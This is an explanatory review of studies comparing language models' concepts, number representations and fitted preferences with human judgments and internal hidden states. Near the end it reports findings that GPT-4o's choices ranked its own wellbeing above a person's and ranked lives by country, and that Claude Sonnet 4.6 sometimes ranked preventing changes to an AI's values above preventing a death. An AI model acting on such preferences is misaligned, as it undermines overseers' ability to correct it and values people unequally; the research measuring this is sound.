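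GPT-4 and Gemini were trained on images as well as text, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM were trained only on text. To see whether images helped, Qihui Xu and colleagues measured how closely each scale was related to vision in people's ratings. GPT-4 improved more over GPT-3.5 on scales that were more closely related to vision, and the strength of that relation accounted for 70% of the variation in improvement across the 18 scales. It accounted for 26% of the variation in Gemini's improvement over PaLM.

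Marjieh and colleagues found no such pattern in their own data. GPT-4's advantage over the average of the other models was 0.15 for colours and 0.16 for pitch and taste, which images can't convey. They attributed the improvement to more or better text. Since GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in many ways, neither comparison isolates the effect of images. A firmer answer would require comparing two models that differ only in whether they were trained on images.

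Besides physical experience, text may also poorly convey emotion and animacy (whether something is alive). In *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (Hong, Shao and Feng, 2026), 20 people and five models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, rated 766 Mandarin words on ten properties. The more capable models' ratings were closer to people's on eight properties, but not reliably closer on emotion or animacy.

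The study then used the ratings to predict how the brain activity of 22 listeners followed that of a storyteller. The largest differences between people's ratings and the models' involved animacy, emotion and social content. This doesn't fit neatly with a simple division into sensory and non-sensory features, because emotion was among the properties Qihui Xu's models captured well. The two results don't strictly conflict, since a model's ratings can correlate with people's and still relate differently to brain activity.

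*Refining the multimodality of semantic representations* (Ciaccio and Rinaldi, 2025) questions how far language can be separated from the senses. People write about how lemons taste and how velvet feels, so a text-only model has indirect access to sensory experience. Such a model may rate taste well because writers have described much of what they taste, so its success doesn't show that taste is irrelevant to the concept of a lemon.

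### Shared concepts or the imprint of human text?

The same doubt applies to every match between model and human judgments in these studies. Models learn from text shaped by its writers' concepts, so a match is likely whether a model has concepts like ours or has only absorbed the patterns those concepts leave in text. A match therefore barely changes the odds between these two explanations.

Results from much simpler programs support the second explanation. FastText and Word2Vec assign each word one fixed vector based on the words that usually appear near it, and they can't answer questions. Studdiford and colleagues found that FastText's vectors matched the human map notably well, even though FastText is far smaller than any of their language models. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the vectors of more than 40 language models group 1,049 items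 into the categories people use, such as furniture and birds. All the models did better than chance, but Word2Vec did about as well as many of them.

Larger models seem to separate similarity from association better than simple word vectors do. FastText, for example, tends to place "coffee" near "cup" because the words occur together, although a drink and a container aren't very similar. On a test of this distinction, Ningyu Xu and colleagues found a correlation with people's ratings of 0.78 for Llama 3 70B's hidden states and 0.46 for FastText. Llama also predicted 52% of people's choices about THINGS objects, compared with 43% for FastText, though inconsistency in people's answers limits the possible score to about 68%. Llama's advantage shows that making better use of text gives a closer match to human judgments, which is still compatible with the imprint explanation.

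Whether the imprint is an objection depends on the claim. Marjieh and colleagues set out to measure how much of perception is recorded in language, so for them the imprint is the finding. Ningyu Xu and colleagues appeal to conceptual role semantics, the view that a concept's meaning lies in its relations to other concepts and its role in thought. On that view, a model that has learned the right relations from text has learned part of the concept, wherever the relations came from. Someone who thinks that having the concept of red requires having seen red will not accept this, however closely the model's judgments match people's.

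The imprint of human text matters more when researchers treat the match between models and people as evidence of independent convergence. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) cites Du's results among several signs that different systems arrive at similar arrangements of concepts. But the models learned from text that people wrote, so their agreement with people is not independent. Simkova, Doerig and colleagues (2026), in *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space*, had 63 people judge the similarity of 100 photographed scenes and, separately, of captions for them. The two sets of judgments converged. If captions preserve much of the arrangement that people see in the scenes, a system that learns from such text could recover that arrangement without discovering anything about the scenes for itself.

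The differences between models and people are more informative. When Llama's hidden states failed to predict which item people picked as the odd one out, people had often chosen by colour or texture. Ningyu Xu and colleagues compare this with people blind from birth, who learn about colour largely by inference and whose knowledge of it differs markedly from sighted people's. The parallel suggests the gap comes from missing visual experience rather than anything peculiar to language models. But missing visual experience doesn't explain Gemini's lack of colour dimensions, since Gemini was trained on images and was given the photographs.

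Shani and colleagues found another difference, which concerned how typical items are of their category. People consider a robin a better example of a bird than a bat is. In most of the models, the correlation between people's typicality ratings and the models' vectors was below 0.2. These were the fixed vectors that a model looks up for each token before its layers process the text, so they may lack knowledge that the model would use in an answer.

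A more specific worry is that models may have memorised published data. The word ratings that Qihui Xu and colleagues used were public and may have been in a model's training data, which could inflate the match. But memorisation doesn't easily explain why the match was worse for the senses and movement, because the published ratings covered those too. New data, such as Marjieh's pitch ratings, avoid this problem but can't remove the broader influence of human writing.

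To measure that influence, researchers would have to change the training text and see how the map changes. Studdiford and colleagues couldn't compare models by training text because developers document so little about it. They propose training open models that differ in one factor at a time, which would also show whether instruction tuning and wider layers cause a better match or are only correlated with it.

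## Choices checked against a model's internal activity

Psychologists can map people's concepts from the choices they make, but can't check the map directly against the concepts in their minds. With an open-weight language model, researchers can make one map from the model's choices and another from its hidden states, then see whether they agree.

### Two word tasks with 5,000 nouns

Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *From Associations to Activations*, ran this test on eight instruction-tuned models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Phi-4. Each model did two tasks with the same 5,000 common English nouns. In the forced-choice task, the model was given a cue word and 16 candidates and had to pick the two most closely related to the cue. Each noun was the cue 313 times, with new candidates each time, so that it was eventually paired with every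 other noun. In the free-association task, the model was given only the cue and wrote five associated words. This was repeated 126 times per cue, with some randomness in the model's answers. Each task yielded a little over 600 usable answers per cue from each model, and the two tasks took more than 17.5 million trials in total.

The answers went into a table with a row for each cue and a column for each response. A word that a model picks for almost any cue says little about a particular one, so the researchers gave distinctive picks more weight. In the forced-choice task, the weight of word $j$ works out at roughly

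$$w_j \approx \log\frac{5000}{n_j}$$

where $n_j$ is the number of cues for which the model picked it. A noun picked for half the cues has a weight of 0.69, and one picked for only 50 has a weight of 4.6. Two cues count as similar if their rows point in similar directions, which happens when the model picks the same distinctive words for both. "Dog" and "wolf" can therefore be similar even if the model never picks one for the other.

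The researchers also computed similarities from the model's hidden states. They recorded each noun's vector at every layer, subtracted the average vector of all the nouns, and compared the directions of the resulting vectors in the same way. They then used RSA to compare the two sets of similarities across 500,000 pairs of nouns.

For comparison, they also correlated the hidden states with three sets of similarities that didn't come from the model. The first came from FastText's word vectors, and the second from BERT, a small language model from 2018. The third was a consensus, the average similarity of each pair of nouns in the hidden states of the other seven models.

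| Source of the similarities | Mean RSA correlation with a model's hidden states | Overlap between the five nearest neighbours of each noun |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus of the other models | 0.74 | 51% |
| Forced choice | 0.43 | 20% |
| FastText | 0.20 | 15% |
| Free association | 0.18 | 18% |
| BERT | 0.11 | 16% |

The correlations are averages over all eight models, all their layers and four ways of obtaining the hidden states. Forced choice recovered a good deal of the internal arrangement from the model's written words alone, so researchers could also use it on closed models that don't return probabilities. Free association did no better than FastText, which contains no information about the model being tested.

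### Why constrained choices recover more

The difference between the tasks comes largely from how many responses two cues can share. In the forced-choice task, a model picked about 610 of the 5,000 nouns for each cue, so two unrelated cues would share about 74 picks by chance ($610^2/5000$). A pair that shares 90 is measurably more similar than a pair that shares 75. In free association, the 600 or so answers to a cue contained only about 22 different words, out of the roughly 18,600 that a typical model used across all cues. Most pairs of cues share no answers and get a similarity of zero, whether they are slightly related or unrelated.

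Forced choice also makes the model compare words it would never have produced on its own. If the cue is "dog" and the 16 candidates include nothing closer than "therapy" and "vacation", the model still has to pick two. Such answers contain information about weak relations, which make up most of the pairs in an RSA. The tasks were nearly equal for the closest relations (last column of the table).

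If the sparse table is the problem, compressing it should improve the match. The researchers tested this by reducing each table to a few hundred dimensions, which merges columns that behave alike. The match improved for free association and stayed about the same for forced choice. The advantage of forced choice was largest for abstract nouns, such as words for feelings and thoughts, and smaller for plants, animals and food.

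### A model's own choices against the consensus

The consensus result limits what a researcher can conclude about an individual model. Averaging seven other models predicts how Llama's hidden states arrange 5,000 nouns better than giving Llama 1.5 million forced-choice trials does. Schiekiera and colleagues point out that forced choice achieves 58% of the consensus's correlation. Squaring the correlations gives the variation each method explains, and forced choice explains only about a third as much as the consensus.

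They also tested whether a model's choices add to what the other sources predict. They fitted a regression to pairs from 80% of the nouns and used it to predict hidden-state similarities among the remaining 20%. FastText, BERT and the consensus together explained 56.9% of the variation in those similarities. Adding forced choice raised this by 2.2 percentage points, and adding free association raised it by 0.2. The gain from forced choice was positive in every model, but it fell to 0.4 points when the researchers didn't subtract the average vector first.

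The models made different choices, even though the gain was small. A classifier trained to tell which model had produced a noun's forced-choice similarities was right 99.96% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Choices therefore contain plenty of information about which model made them, but little of it helps to predict how that model's hidden states differ from those of the other models. Some of this information may come from response habits. The models saw each list of candidates in only one order, so a position bias could have lowered a model's similarities in a recognisable way.

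The consensus still left about 43% of the variation unexplained. The comparison also puts the choices at somewhat of a disadvantage. The consensus averages many layers of seven models and comes from the same prompts as the hidden states it predicts, while each forced-choice similarity comes from two rows of yes-or-no picks. More trials might close part of the gap. For now, a map of a model's choices is better evidence of what language models have in common than of how one model differs from the rest.

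### The layer and the prompt matter

A noun's vector depends on the layer and the surrounding text, so Schiekiera and colleagues obtained the vectors in four ways. One was to average each noun's vector over 50 sentences from the web. The other three were to put the noun in the question "What is the meaning of the word...?" or in the instructions for either of the two tasks.

With the averaged sentences, the mean correlation between forced choice and hidden states was 0.35, and the match was best about 72% of the way through the layers. With the other three prompts, the mean correlation was between 0.43 and 0.46, and the match was best at about 30%. The mean for individual models ranged from 0.08 (Qwen 2.5 7B with averaged sentences) to 0.55 (Gemma 2 9B with the forced-choice instructions), so a researcher who tried only one model and one prompt could have found almost no correlation or a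 moderate one.

Forced choice matched the hidden states just as well when the prompt contained the instructions for free association. This suggests that the task instructions didn't give a better match just because the model had read the same instructions when it made its choices. The consensus also improved, from 0.57 with averaged sentences to about 0.80 with the other prompts. Natural sentences mix a noun's different senses and topics, which probably blurs the similarities whatever the researcher compares them with.

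### Weber's law

Nobody knows in advance how 5,000 nouns should be arranged. Numbers, durations and distances are easier to study because their true sizes are known and psychologists have a precise theory of how people represent size.

In 1834 the physiologist Ernst Weber observed that the smallest difference people can notice grows in proportion to what they are comparing. If $S$ is the size of a stimulus and $\Delta S$ the smallest noticeable change, then

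$$\frac{\Delta S}{S} = k$$

The constant $k$ is called the Weber fraction. Someone with a Weber fraction of 0.20 can just tell 100 from 120, but needs 1,200 to notice a difference from 1,000. On a logarithmic scale, these two steps have the same length:

$$\log 120 - \log 100 = \log 1200 - \log 1000 = \log 1.2$$

Weber's law is therefore what we would expect if the mind spaced sizes logarithmically and every position on that scale were equally blurred. Moyer and Landauer found a similar effect for written numbers in 1967: people take longer to say which of two digits is larger when the digits are close in value.

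One explanation for logarithmic spacing is that small sizes are more common than large ones, so a system with limited capacity does best to devote more of its scale to them. Small numbers are also more common in the text language models are trained on. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) counted about 6 million whole numbers in web text and found that a number ten times as large was about one-sixth as common. Models have no nerve cells that use energy, so logarithmic spacing in a model would suggest that input statistics can produce it without biological limits.

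### Logarithmic spacing and poor judgment

Cacioli put 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000, 19 durations from a second to a year, and 14 distances from a metre to 1,000 kilometres into five short sentences each, and recorded the hidden states of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B for them. Cacioli then used representational similarity analysis (RSA) to compare how far apart the hidden states were with two predictions. The gap between 100 and 1,000 should be 100 times the gap between 1 and 10 if spacing is linear, and equal to it if spacing is logarithmic.

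The logarithmic prediction fitted better than the linear one in both models, for all three kinds of quantity, at each of the 16 layers in the main analysis, all in the upper half of the network. For numbers in Llama, its correlation with the hidden states was 0.93 to 0.96 at the best layers, compared with 0.51 to 0.69 for the linear prediction. Cacioli later added Qwen 2.5 7B, which also had logarithm-like spacing at every main layer. For durations, a slightly less compressed curve sometimes fitted better than the logarithm.

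The models' answers were much less orderly. On questions such as whether "three dozen" or "twenty-eight" is larger, Llama was right 78.5% of the time and Mistral 74.8%. Llama did better when the ratio of the two quantities was larger, as Weber's law predicts. Cacioli estimated Llama's Weber fraction at 0.20, which is within the human range. Mistral's accuracy depended more on the absolute difference than on the ratio.

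Llama resembles people less closely than its Weber fraction of 0.20 would imply. The confidence interval runs from 0.04 to 0.36, and Llama's accuracies don't follow the human pattern. A person with a Weber fraction of 0.20 and normally distributed errors would be right about 57% of the time when two quantities differ by 5%, and nearly always when one is three times the other. Llama's accuracy rose only from 75% to 89% over the same range.

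On durations and distances, both models were at chance, with accuracies between 47% and 50%. Cacioli calls this geometry without competence, but a simpler explanation is that the models may have failed to convert units. The questions mixed units, such as "1 year" and "200 days", so a model could fail even if it represents durations well. Cacioli had planned to repeat the test with a single unit if the models' hidden states for "120 seconds" and "2 minutes" weren't similar. They weren't, but Cacioli left the repeat for later work.

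The units also make the spacing harder to interpret, a problem the result for numbers doesn't have. Phrases about seconds, minutes, days and years may form an ordered series just because of the words they appear near in text, and such a series would look roughly logarithmic when the durations run from a second to a year.

Mistral is a clearer example of a model that doesn't use what its hidden states contain. When asked which of two ordinary numerals was larger, such as 47 or 83, it kept choosing the same position, so it was right exactly half the time. Yet its hidden states spaced the numbers as regularly as those of Llama, which got 99.9% of these questions right. The base version of Llama 3 8B also had the spacing but answered the questions at chance, so the spacing arises before instruction tuning, and the ability to answer depends on the tuning.

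Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, found an even wider gap with questions such as "Which is larger, $5.7 \times 10^2$ or 580?" Seven open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answered correctly between 50% and 70% of the time. Linear probes trained on the hidden states at the end of the question picked the larger number 93.5% to 98.9% of the time. Llama 2 and Mistral almost always answered with the second number, whether or not it was larger.

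The probes had an advantage because they were trained on the task, while the models saw only one example. After fine-tuning, the models' answers averaged 91.6%. The models could therefore easily learn to use the information, though it had little influence on their answers before fine-tuning. Yuchi and colleagues stress that a probe can show that a model represents information, but not that the model uses it.

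### Changing the hidden states

Cacioli altered a model's hidden states to find out which layers it uses. Cacioli first used regression to find the direction in which the hidden states move as the logarithm of a number grows, then shifted them along this direction while the model compared two quantities, and recorded how much the answer probabilities changed. Shifts in ten random directions served as a control.

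In Llama, a shift at layer 5 changed the probability by 2.8 percentage points on average, 4.1 times as much as a random shift. At layer 23, where the logarithmic spacing was clearest, the effect was only 1.2 times that of a random shift. The early layers, where the spacing was weakest, seemed to matter more for the comparison. Yuchi and colleagues found a similar pattern using correlations. Their probes worked best in late layers, but the accuracy of probes in the first three layers better predicted which models would answer well. They suspect that the clear representations in late layers form too late to be useful.

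The intervention is suggestive at best. In Mistral the ratio was 2.9 in early layers and 2.3 in late ones, so the contrast comes mainly from one other model. The experiment was also an exploratory follow-up to a planned version whose prediction failed. In the planned version, the models compared plain numerals almost perfectly, so a shift could make little difference. Cacioli also tested only one direction, although many would have fitted the numbers perfectly, because each hidden state has 4,096 dimensions and there were only 26 numbers. Finally, a late layer could use a number's size in a way that a shift along a straight line doesn't affect.

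### Linear, logarithmic or digit by digit?

Other researchers have reached different conclusions about how models represent numbers. Zhu and colleagues found that a linear probe could estimate a number's value from the hidden states, and concluded that the encoding is linear. *Number Representations in LLMs* (2025) used principal component analysis and found that large numbers are squeezed together, a pattern that a linear probe may overlook, according to the paper. Cacioli argues that the two results are compatible because a logarithmic curve is nearly straight over short stretches, so a linear probe can do fairly well on it, while RSA detects the curve's overall shape.

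Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, made a more serious challenge. They started from the errors that Llama 3 8B makes in addition. If a model stored a total of 833 as a position on a line, it should sometimes slip to 831 or 834. Its wrong answers were more like 633 or 823, with a single digit changed. Levy and Geva therefore proposed that the model stores each digit separately, as a point on a circle:

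$$\text{digit } t \;\to\; \left(\cos\frac{2\pi t}{10},\ \sin\frac{2\pi t}{10}\right)$$

On the circle, 9 is next to both 8 and 0. Probes for these circles recovered all the digits of a number about 91% of the time in Llama and 92% in Mistral. Probing a single circle for the whole value gave the right answer less than 1% of the time.

Levy and Geva also edited the digit code at layer 3 while the model completed prompts like "375 + 0 =". Moving a digit to the opposite side of its circle should change it by 5, so editing the tens digit of 375 should produce 325. The model gave exactly the intended number 10% to 15% of the time and came close about half the time. An edit that assumed a linear code produced the intended number less than 1% of the time. The digit code therefore affects the output, but because the edits missed so often, it is unlikely to be the only code the model uses.

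Cacioli's data can't rule out a digit code. In a control, logarithmic size explained 55–63% of the variation in the distances between hidden states, and digit count explained only 8–15%. But the control didn't test whether the hidden states encode which digits a number contains. Apart from 15, every number above 9 in the set ended in 0, so a code for the last digit would have been hard to detect. Cacioli also planned to search for repeating patterns if the other models fitted poorly, which they didn't, so the search never took place.

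In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) found that different model families represent numbers with wave-like codes so similar that they are largely interchangeable. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) summarises work by Kantamneni and Tegmark, who found a code with both a linear and a repeating part, like a helix. The height of a point on the helix gives the number's approximate size, and the point's angle can give the number's last digit. Methods that measure overall distance would mainly detect the height, and methods that look for circles would detect the angle.

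However, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report in *Convergent Evolution* that a repeating pattern doesn't guarantee a usable code. They found patterns that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers in all the models they examined, and even in a plain count of how often each number occurs in text. They then trained different kinds of network on the same text and tested whether a linear probe could read a number's last digit from its vector. The probe succeeded on a network of the design most language models use, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.85. On an LSTM, an older design, it did no better than chance, although the repeating pattern was stronger.

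They prove that this can happen by placing a number with last digit $r$ and $m$ tens at position $r + Bm$ on a line. If $B$ is tiny, all the numbers ending in 7 lie close to 7, and a probe can easily pick them out. If $B$ is 1, then 37 and 46 both lie at 10, and no probe can separate them. But in both cases, the average position of the numbers ending in 7 is exactly one unit above the average for those ending in 6, and the strength of the repeating pattern depends only on these averages.

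Models' similarity judgments also reflect both the size of numbers and the digits used to write them. In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) had six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rate the similarity of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999. Logarithmic distance alone explained about 61% of the variation in the ratings. Edit distance, the number of character changes needed to turn one numeral into the other, explained 21% alone. By this measure, 100 is as close to 200 as to 101. Together, the two distances explained 73%. Telling the models to treat the numerals as numbers reduced the influence of edit distance but didn't remove it. The hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B, the only model the researchers probed internally, reflected the same mixture.

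### What RSA can't show without intervention

All the correlations between choices and hidden states leave open whether the arrangement of the hidden states produces the choices. A network can rearrange its hidden states without changing a single answer. Suppose each concept has two coordinates, with hammer at (0, 0), saw at (1, 0) and cobra at (0, 3). Hammer is closer to saw. Now multiply the first coordinate by 10 and have the next layer divide it by 10 again. Saw moves to (10, 0), so hammer is closer to cobra, but everything after the next layer stays the same. In general, if $h$ is a hidden state, $W$ the weights that read it, and $Q$ any transformation that can be undone, then

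$$W h = (W Q^{-1})(Q h)$$

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out all the ways simple networks with two layers of weights can produce the same outputs with different hidden states. The hidden states can vary so much that they could arrange those for a set of items in the shape of an elephant without affecting the outputs. They then arranged the hidden states of a more realistic network, which recognises handwritten digits, as two elephants without changing the label it gave to any training image. Networks can also have identical hidden states but different outputs, because later layers can use those states differently.

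Ordinary training is unlikely to produce an elephant. Braun and colleagues prove that the task and the data fully determine the similarities if the network also keeps its weights, or its hidden states and output weights, as small as possible. Networks that have to withstand random disturbances to their weights reach such solutions, and training may also favour them. RSA is a reliable guide to function in these cases, but a researcher can't tell from the RSA correlation alone whether a language model is one of these cases.

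*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) found in its experiments that two systems with almost identical representations, by its measure, almost always performed alike, although systems often performed alike without similar representations. This finding is probably compatible with Braun's proof, because what someone could read out of a hidden state may differ from what the network's later layers do with it. The finding also applies only to nearly identical representations, and a correlation of 0.43 is far from that.

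RSA can also give too much weight to the features that are easiest to represent. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to report two features of its input, one easy to compute and one hard. It reported both perfectly, but the easy feature accounted for over half of the variation in its hidden states and the hard one for about 5%. According to RSA, the network closely resembled one that computed only the easy feature and hardly resembled one that computed only the hard feature. If language models have the same imbalance, an RSA of their concepts could mostly reflect broad distinctions, such as living versus non-living, and miss finer ones that matter just as much to their answers.

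Lampinen and colleagues therefore adopt a stricter standard for calling a pattern of activity a representation. Researchers must be able to decode the information from it reliably, and changing the pattern must change the behaviour in the expected way.

### Following a curve through the hidden states

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence so far that the geometry itself can matter. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and averaged its hidden states at layer 28 for each correct answer. The seven averages lie on a loop, in the order of the week. The output probabilities also form a loop, because when the model answers "Friday", it gives most of the remaining probability to Thursday and Saturday.

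Distances along the first loop correlated 0.99 with distances along the second. The correlation was 0.89 for months and 0.999 for letters of the alphabet and people's ages, which lie on open curves. Straight-line distances between the hidden states, which ordinary RSA would use, correlated less well with the outputs, at 0.89 for weekdays and 0.36 for ages.

The researchers then replaced the model's hidden state with points between one answer and another, either along the curve or along a straight line. Along the curve, the most probable answer moved through the days in order, but along the straight line the probability jumped between days that aren't adjacent, and unrelated words sometimes became more probable than any day. Averaged over the four tasks, the outputs on the straight line were 2.8 times as far from the model's normal outputs as those on the curve.

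They also worked backwards, choosing a natural sequence of outputs and searching for hidden states that would produce it. These states followed the original curve more closely than a straight line did. The fit was good for weekdays ($R^2 = 0.77$, compared with 0.42 for the straight line) but only moderate for ages (0.47 compared with 0.24).

These results make Cacioli's weak effect in late layers harder to interpret, because Cacioli moved the hidden states in a straight line. If the numbers lie on a curve, this could put the model in states it never normally enters. Cacioli also altered the representation of quantities that the model still had to compare, whereas Wurgaft and colleagues altered a state that encodes the answer, four layers before the end of the network, where a close link with the output is least surprising.

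Wurgaft and colleagues chose concepts that have a known order and whose names are themselves the answers. They don't know whether the method would work for something like sycophancy, which has no such order and shows up over whole replies. The 5,000 nouns pose a similar problem, since nobody knows what curve or surface they lie on. Schiekiera and colleagues propose a more modest test, altering or removing particular parts of the hidden states and checking whether the model's forced choices shift as predicted.

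## Preference scales built from forced choices

Researchers can ask a model which of two outcomes it would prefer, then use scaling to place the outcomes on a line from least to most favoured. Economists call an outcome's position on this line its utility.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, fitted utilities to the choices of 23 models, from small open-weight ones to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They had the models choose among 500 outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They concluded that large models have coherent value systems, some of which rank the lives of people in one country above those in another. Later studies have questioned whether the choices express preferences and whether models act on them.

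### Fitting a utility to each outcome

Each prompt described two outcomes, asked which state of the world the model would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. In most experiments the researchers asked ten times at a temperature of 1.0, then swapped the order of the outcomes and asked again. Since 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, they began with a random selection. They then added pairs of outcomes that had close estimated utilities and had appeared in few comparisons.

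They fitted Thurstone's law, with a mean $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$ for each outcome:

$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

$\Phi$ converts a distance in standard deviations into a probability. If $x$ has a mean of 1, $y$ has a mean of 0 and both spreads are 1, the model should choose $x$ 76% of the time. If the spread of $y$ is 3 instead, this falls to 62%. A large spread therefore means that the model ranks the outcome inconsistently.

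The researchers tested the choices for coherence in three ways. They first checked transitivity: if a model prefers a kayak to a horse and a horse to a parrot, it should prefer the kayak to the parrot. The largest models violated this in fewer than 1% of sets of three, compared with 25% for random answers. The second test measured how often the fitted utilities predicted a model's choices in held-out pairs. The third used lotteries, such as a 50% chance of $100, whose utility should equal the average utility of the possible results. Models with higher scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, did better on all three tests.

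*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) found a similar trend when 20 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, chose which of two questions to answer. The correlation between capability and the rate of cycles was -0.67. Position bias explains some of this correlation, because a model that keeps picking the first option produces cycles whatever it prefers. Without the most biased models, the correlation was -0.60 for questions and -0.25 (not significant) for a second set of choices, between professional tasks.

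A single ordering can summarise transitive choices, but the choices don't show where that ordering comes from. Someone who always picked the alphabetically first outcome would never produce a cycle, and a scale fitted to some of their choices would predict the rest, even though they cared about none of the outcomes. The outcomes in the 2025 study also differed enormously, so a model needs only a rough ordering to choose consistently between, for example, a kayak and an asteroid strike.

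A single ordering may not be the best summary of a model's preferences. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) had open-weight models choose between every pair of items in four sets, with questions such as which joke is funnier, and found that multiple orderings predicted the choices better than one.

Mazeika and colleagues also trained linear probes to predict the utilities from hidden states. In large models, the probes predicted choices nearly as well as utilities fitted directly to the choices. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026) describes a follow-up by Ren and colleagues, who had models choose among experiences they could go through. Probes predicted 82.9% of the choices, and the fitted utilities predicted 84.6%. The hidden states therefore contain the preference ordering, but as with the probes for numbers, this doesn't prove that the model uses it.

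### Exchange rates between lives

To compare how much a model values different goods, Mazeika and colleagues asked about varying quantities, such as the number of people saved in a given country. For each good $X$ they fitted a curve to the utilities of different quantities $N$:

$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X$$

The exchange rate between two goods is the ratio of quantities at which their utilities are equal. If Japanese and American lives have the same slope $a$, the number of American lives equal to one Japanese life is

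$$N = e^{(b_{\text{Japan}} - b_{\text{US}})/a}$$

Suppose $a$ is 0.5, $b_{\text{Japan}}$ is 0.65 and $b_{\text{US}}$ is -0.50 (invented figures). The two $b$ values differ by 1.15, so $N = e^{1.15/0.5}$, or about 10. That is roughly the rate Mazeika and colleagues report for GPT-4o. They also found that GPT-4o's choices ranked lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

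An exchange rate sounds more definite than the choices behind it. The table varies the invented figures, with all spreads set to 1:

| Slope $a$ | Gap between the countries | How often the model picks one Japanese life over one American life | American lives equal to one Japanese life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.15 | 79% | 10 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 71% | 5 |
| 0.1 | 0.23 | 56% | 10 |

A drop from 79% to 71% halves the rate. In the last row, the model hardly distinguishes the two countries, but it hardly distinguishes one life from ten either, so the rate is as high as in the first row. A rate of ten to one can therefore come from a strong preference between countries or from a weak response to numbers. Telling these apart requires looking at the slope as well as the rate.

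### How a forced choice can manufacture a preference

Mazeika's prompt had no option for valuing both outcomes equally. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested whether this mattered by asking GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 of the same countries. GPT-4o favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale with no midpoint. When they added a midpoint labelled "No preference", it chose that in every comparison, so all 11 countries received the same score.

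A small calculation shows how both results can come from one model. Suppose that GPT-4o, when allowed to, would answer "equal" 98% of the time, "Japan" 1.5% of the time and "the United States" 0.5% of the time (invented figures). If removing the first answer leaves the odds between the other two unchanged, as Luce's axiom requires, the forced choice is

$$P(\text{Japan}) = \frac{1.5}{1.5 + 0.5} = 75\%$$

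A model that chose Japan three times out of four without ever regarding the lives as equal would produce the same fitted scale. If whatever breaks the ties also ranks the other countries consistently, the scale will pass the tests of transitivity and held-out prediction.

*Utility Engineering* predates this criticism but partly answers it. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it picked the option labeled "A" whether that was the money or the car. It consistently chose the money when the sum was raised to $10,000, and the car when it was lowered to $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues argue that always picking "A" is how the model expresses indifference. Averaging over the two orders turns such answers into a 50% preference, and this made the fitted utilities predict held-out choices better in many models.

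An ordinary position bias would produce the same pattern, because it changes the answer only when the options are close, so the example doesn't establish that the model uses "A" as a signal. Either way, averaging over the two orders can't correct for a tie broken by content, because if the word "Japan" decides the answer, Japan wins in both orders.

Khan's result has a weakness too, because "no preference" is the socially approved answer to a question about whose life matters more. A model might give that answer and still favour some countries when it has to choose. Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that GPT-4o may deny such a preference if asked directly. Khan and colleagues tested only GPT-4o in their experiment, and averaged ratings instead of calculating exchange rates.

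Choices between unequal numbers of lives would separate the two explanations better. A model that values all lives equally and uses country only to break ties should save two Americans over one Japanese person, while a model that values one Japanese life as much as ten American lives should save the Japanese person. Researchers can check this from the choices alone, without fitting a curve.

Models often express indecision when they are allowed to. *Mind the Gap* (2026) gave 24 models the options "equal preference" and "depends" in questions about their stated preferences. The models chose one of these between 48.2% and 100% of the time, depending on the model. A forced choice hides both indifference and dependence on context, and a model that answers "depends" may still have a firm preference in each specific case.

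Other format changes also affect the results. Khan and colleagues gave five models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, 180 questions from opinion surveys. They reversed the order of the answer scale, or asked for a number instead of the full answer. These changes often shifted the models' answers by more than the standard deviation between the average answers of people in 15 countries. In a simulated hiring task, the models compared cover letters that differed in cultural tone, such as individualist or collectivist. Having the models rate each letter separately instead significantly changed the measured preference on three of six cultural dimensions.

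### Utilities in other settings

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o's utilities depended on the prompt. They translated the questions into six other languages, changed the labels and wording, and placed the questions after long stretches of unrelated programming text. The utilities remained highly correlated across these changes, but none of the changes gave the model a different reason for choosing.

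In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models make the same kind of choice with no stated task and while planning a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The models reasoned briefly before each answer. Across 50 outcomes, the rankings from different settings correlated at 0.96 on average, but 60.8% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two settings. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing one death in a given world region for six of seven regions when writing a school essay, but for none when writing a news article.

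The correlation was high despite the many changes because very different outcomes kept their order, while outcomes of the same kind, such as deaths in different regions, changed rank. These changes are a problem for the claim about the value of lives in different countries, which depends on comparing outcomes of the same kind.

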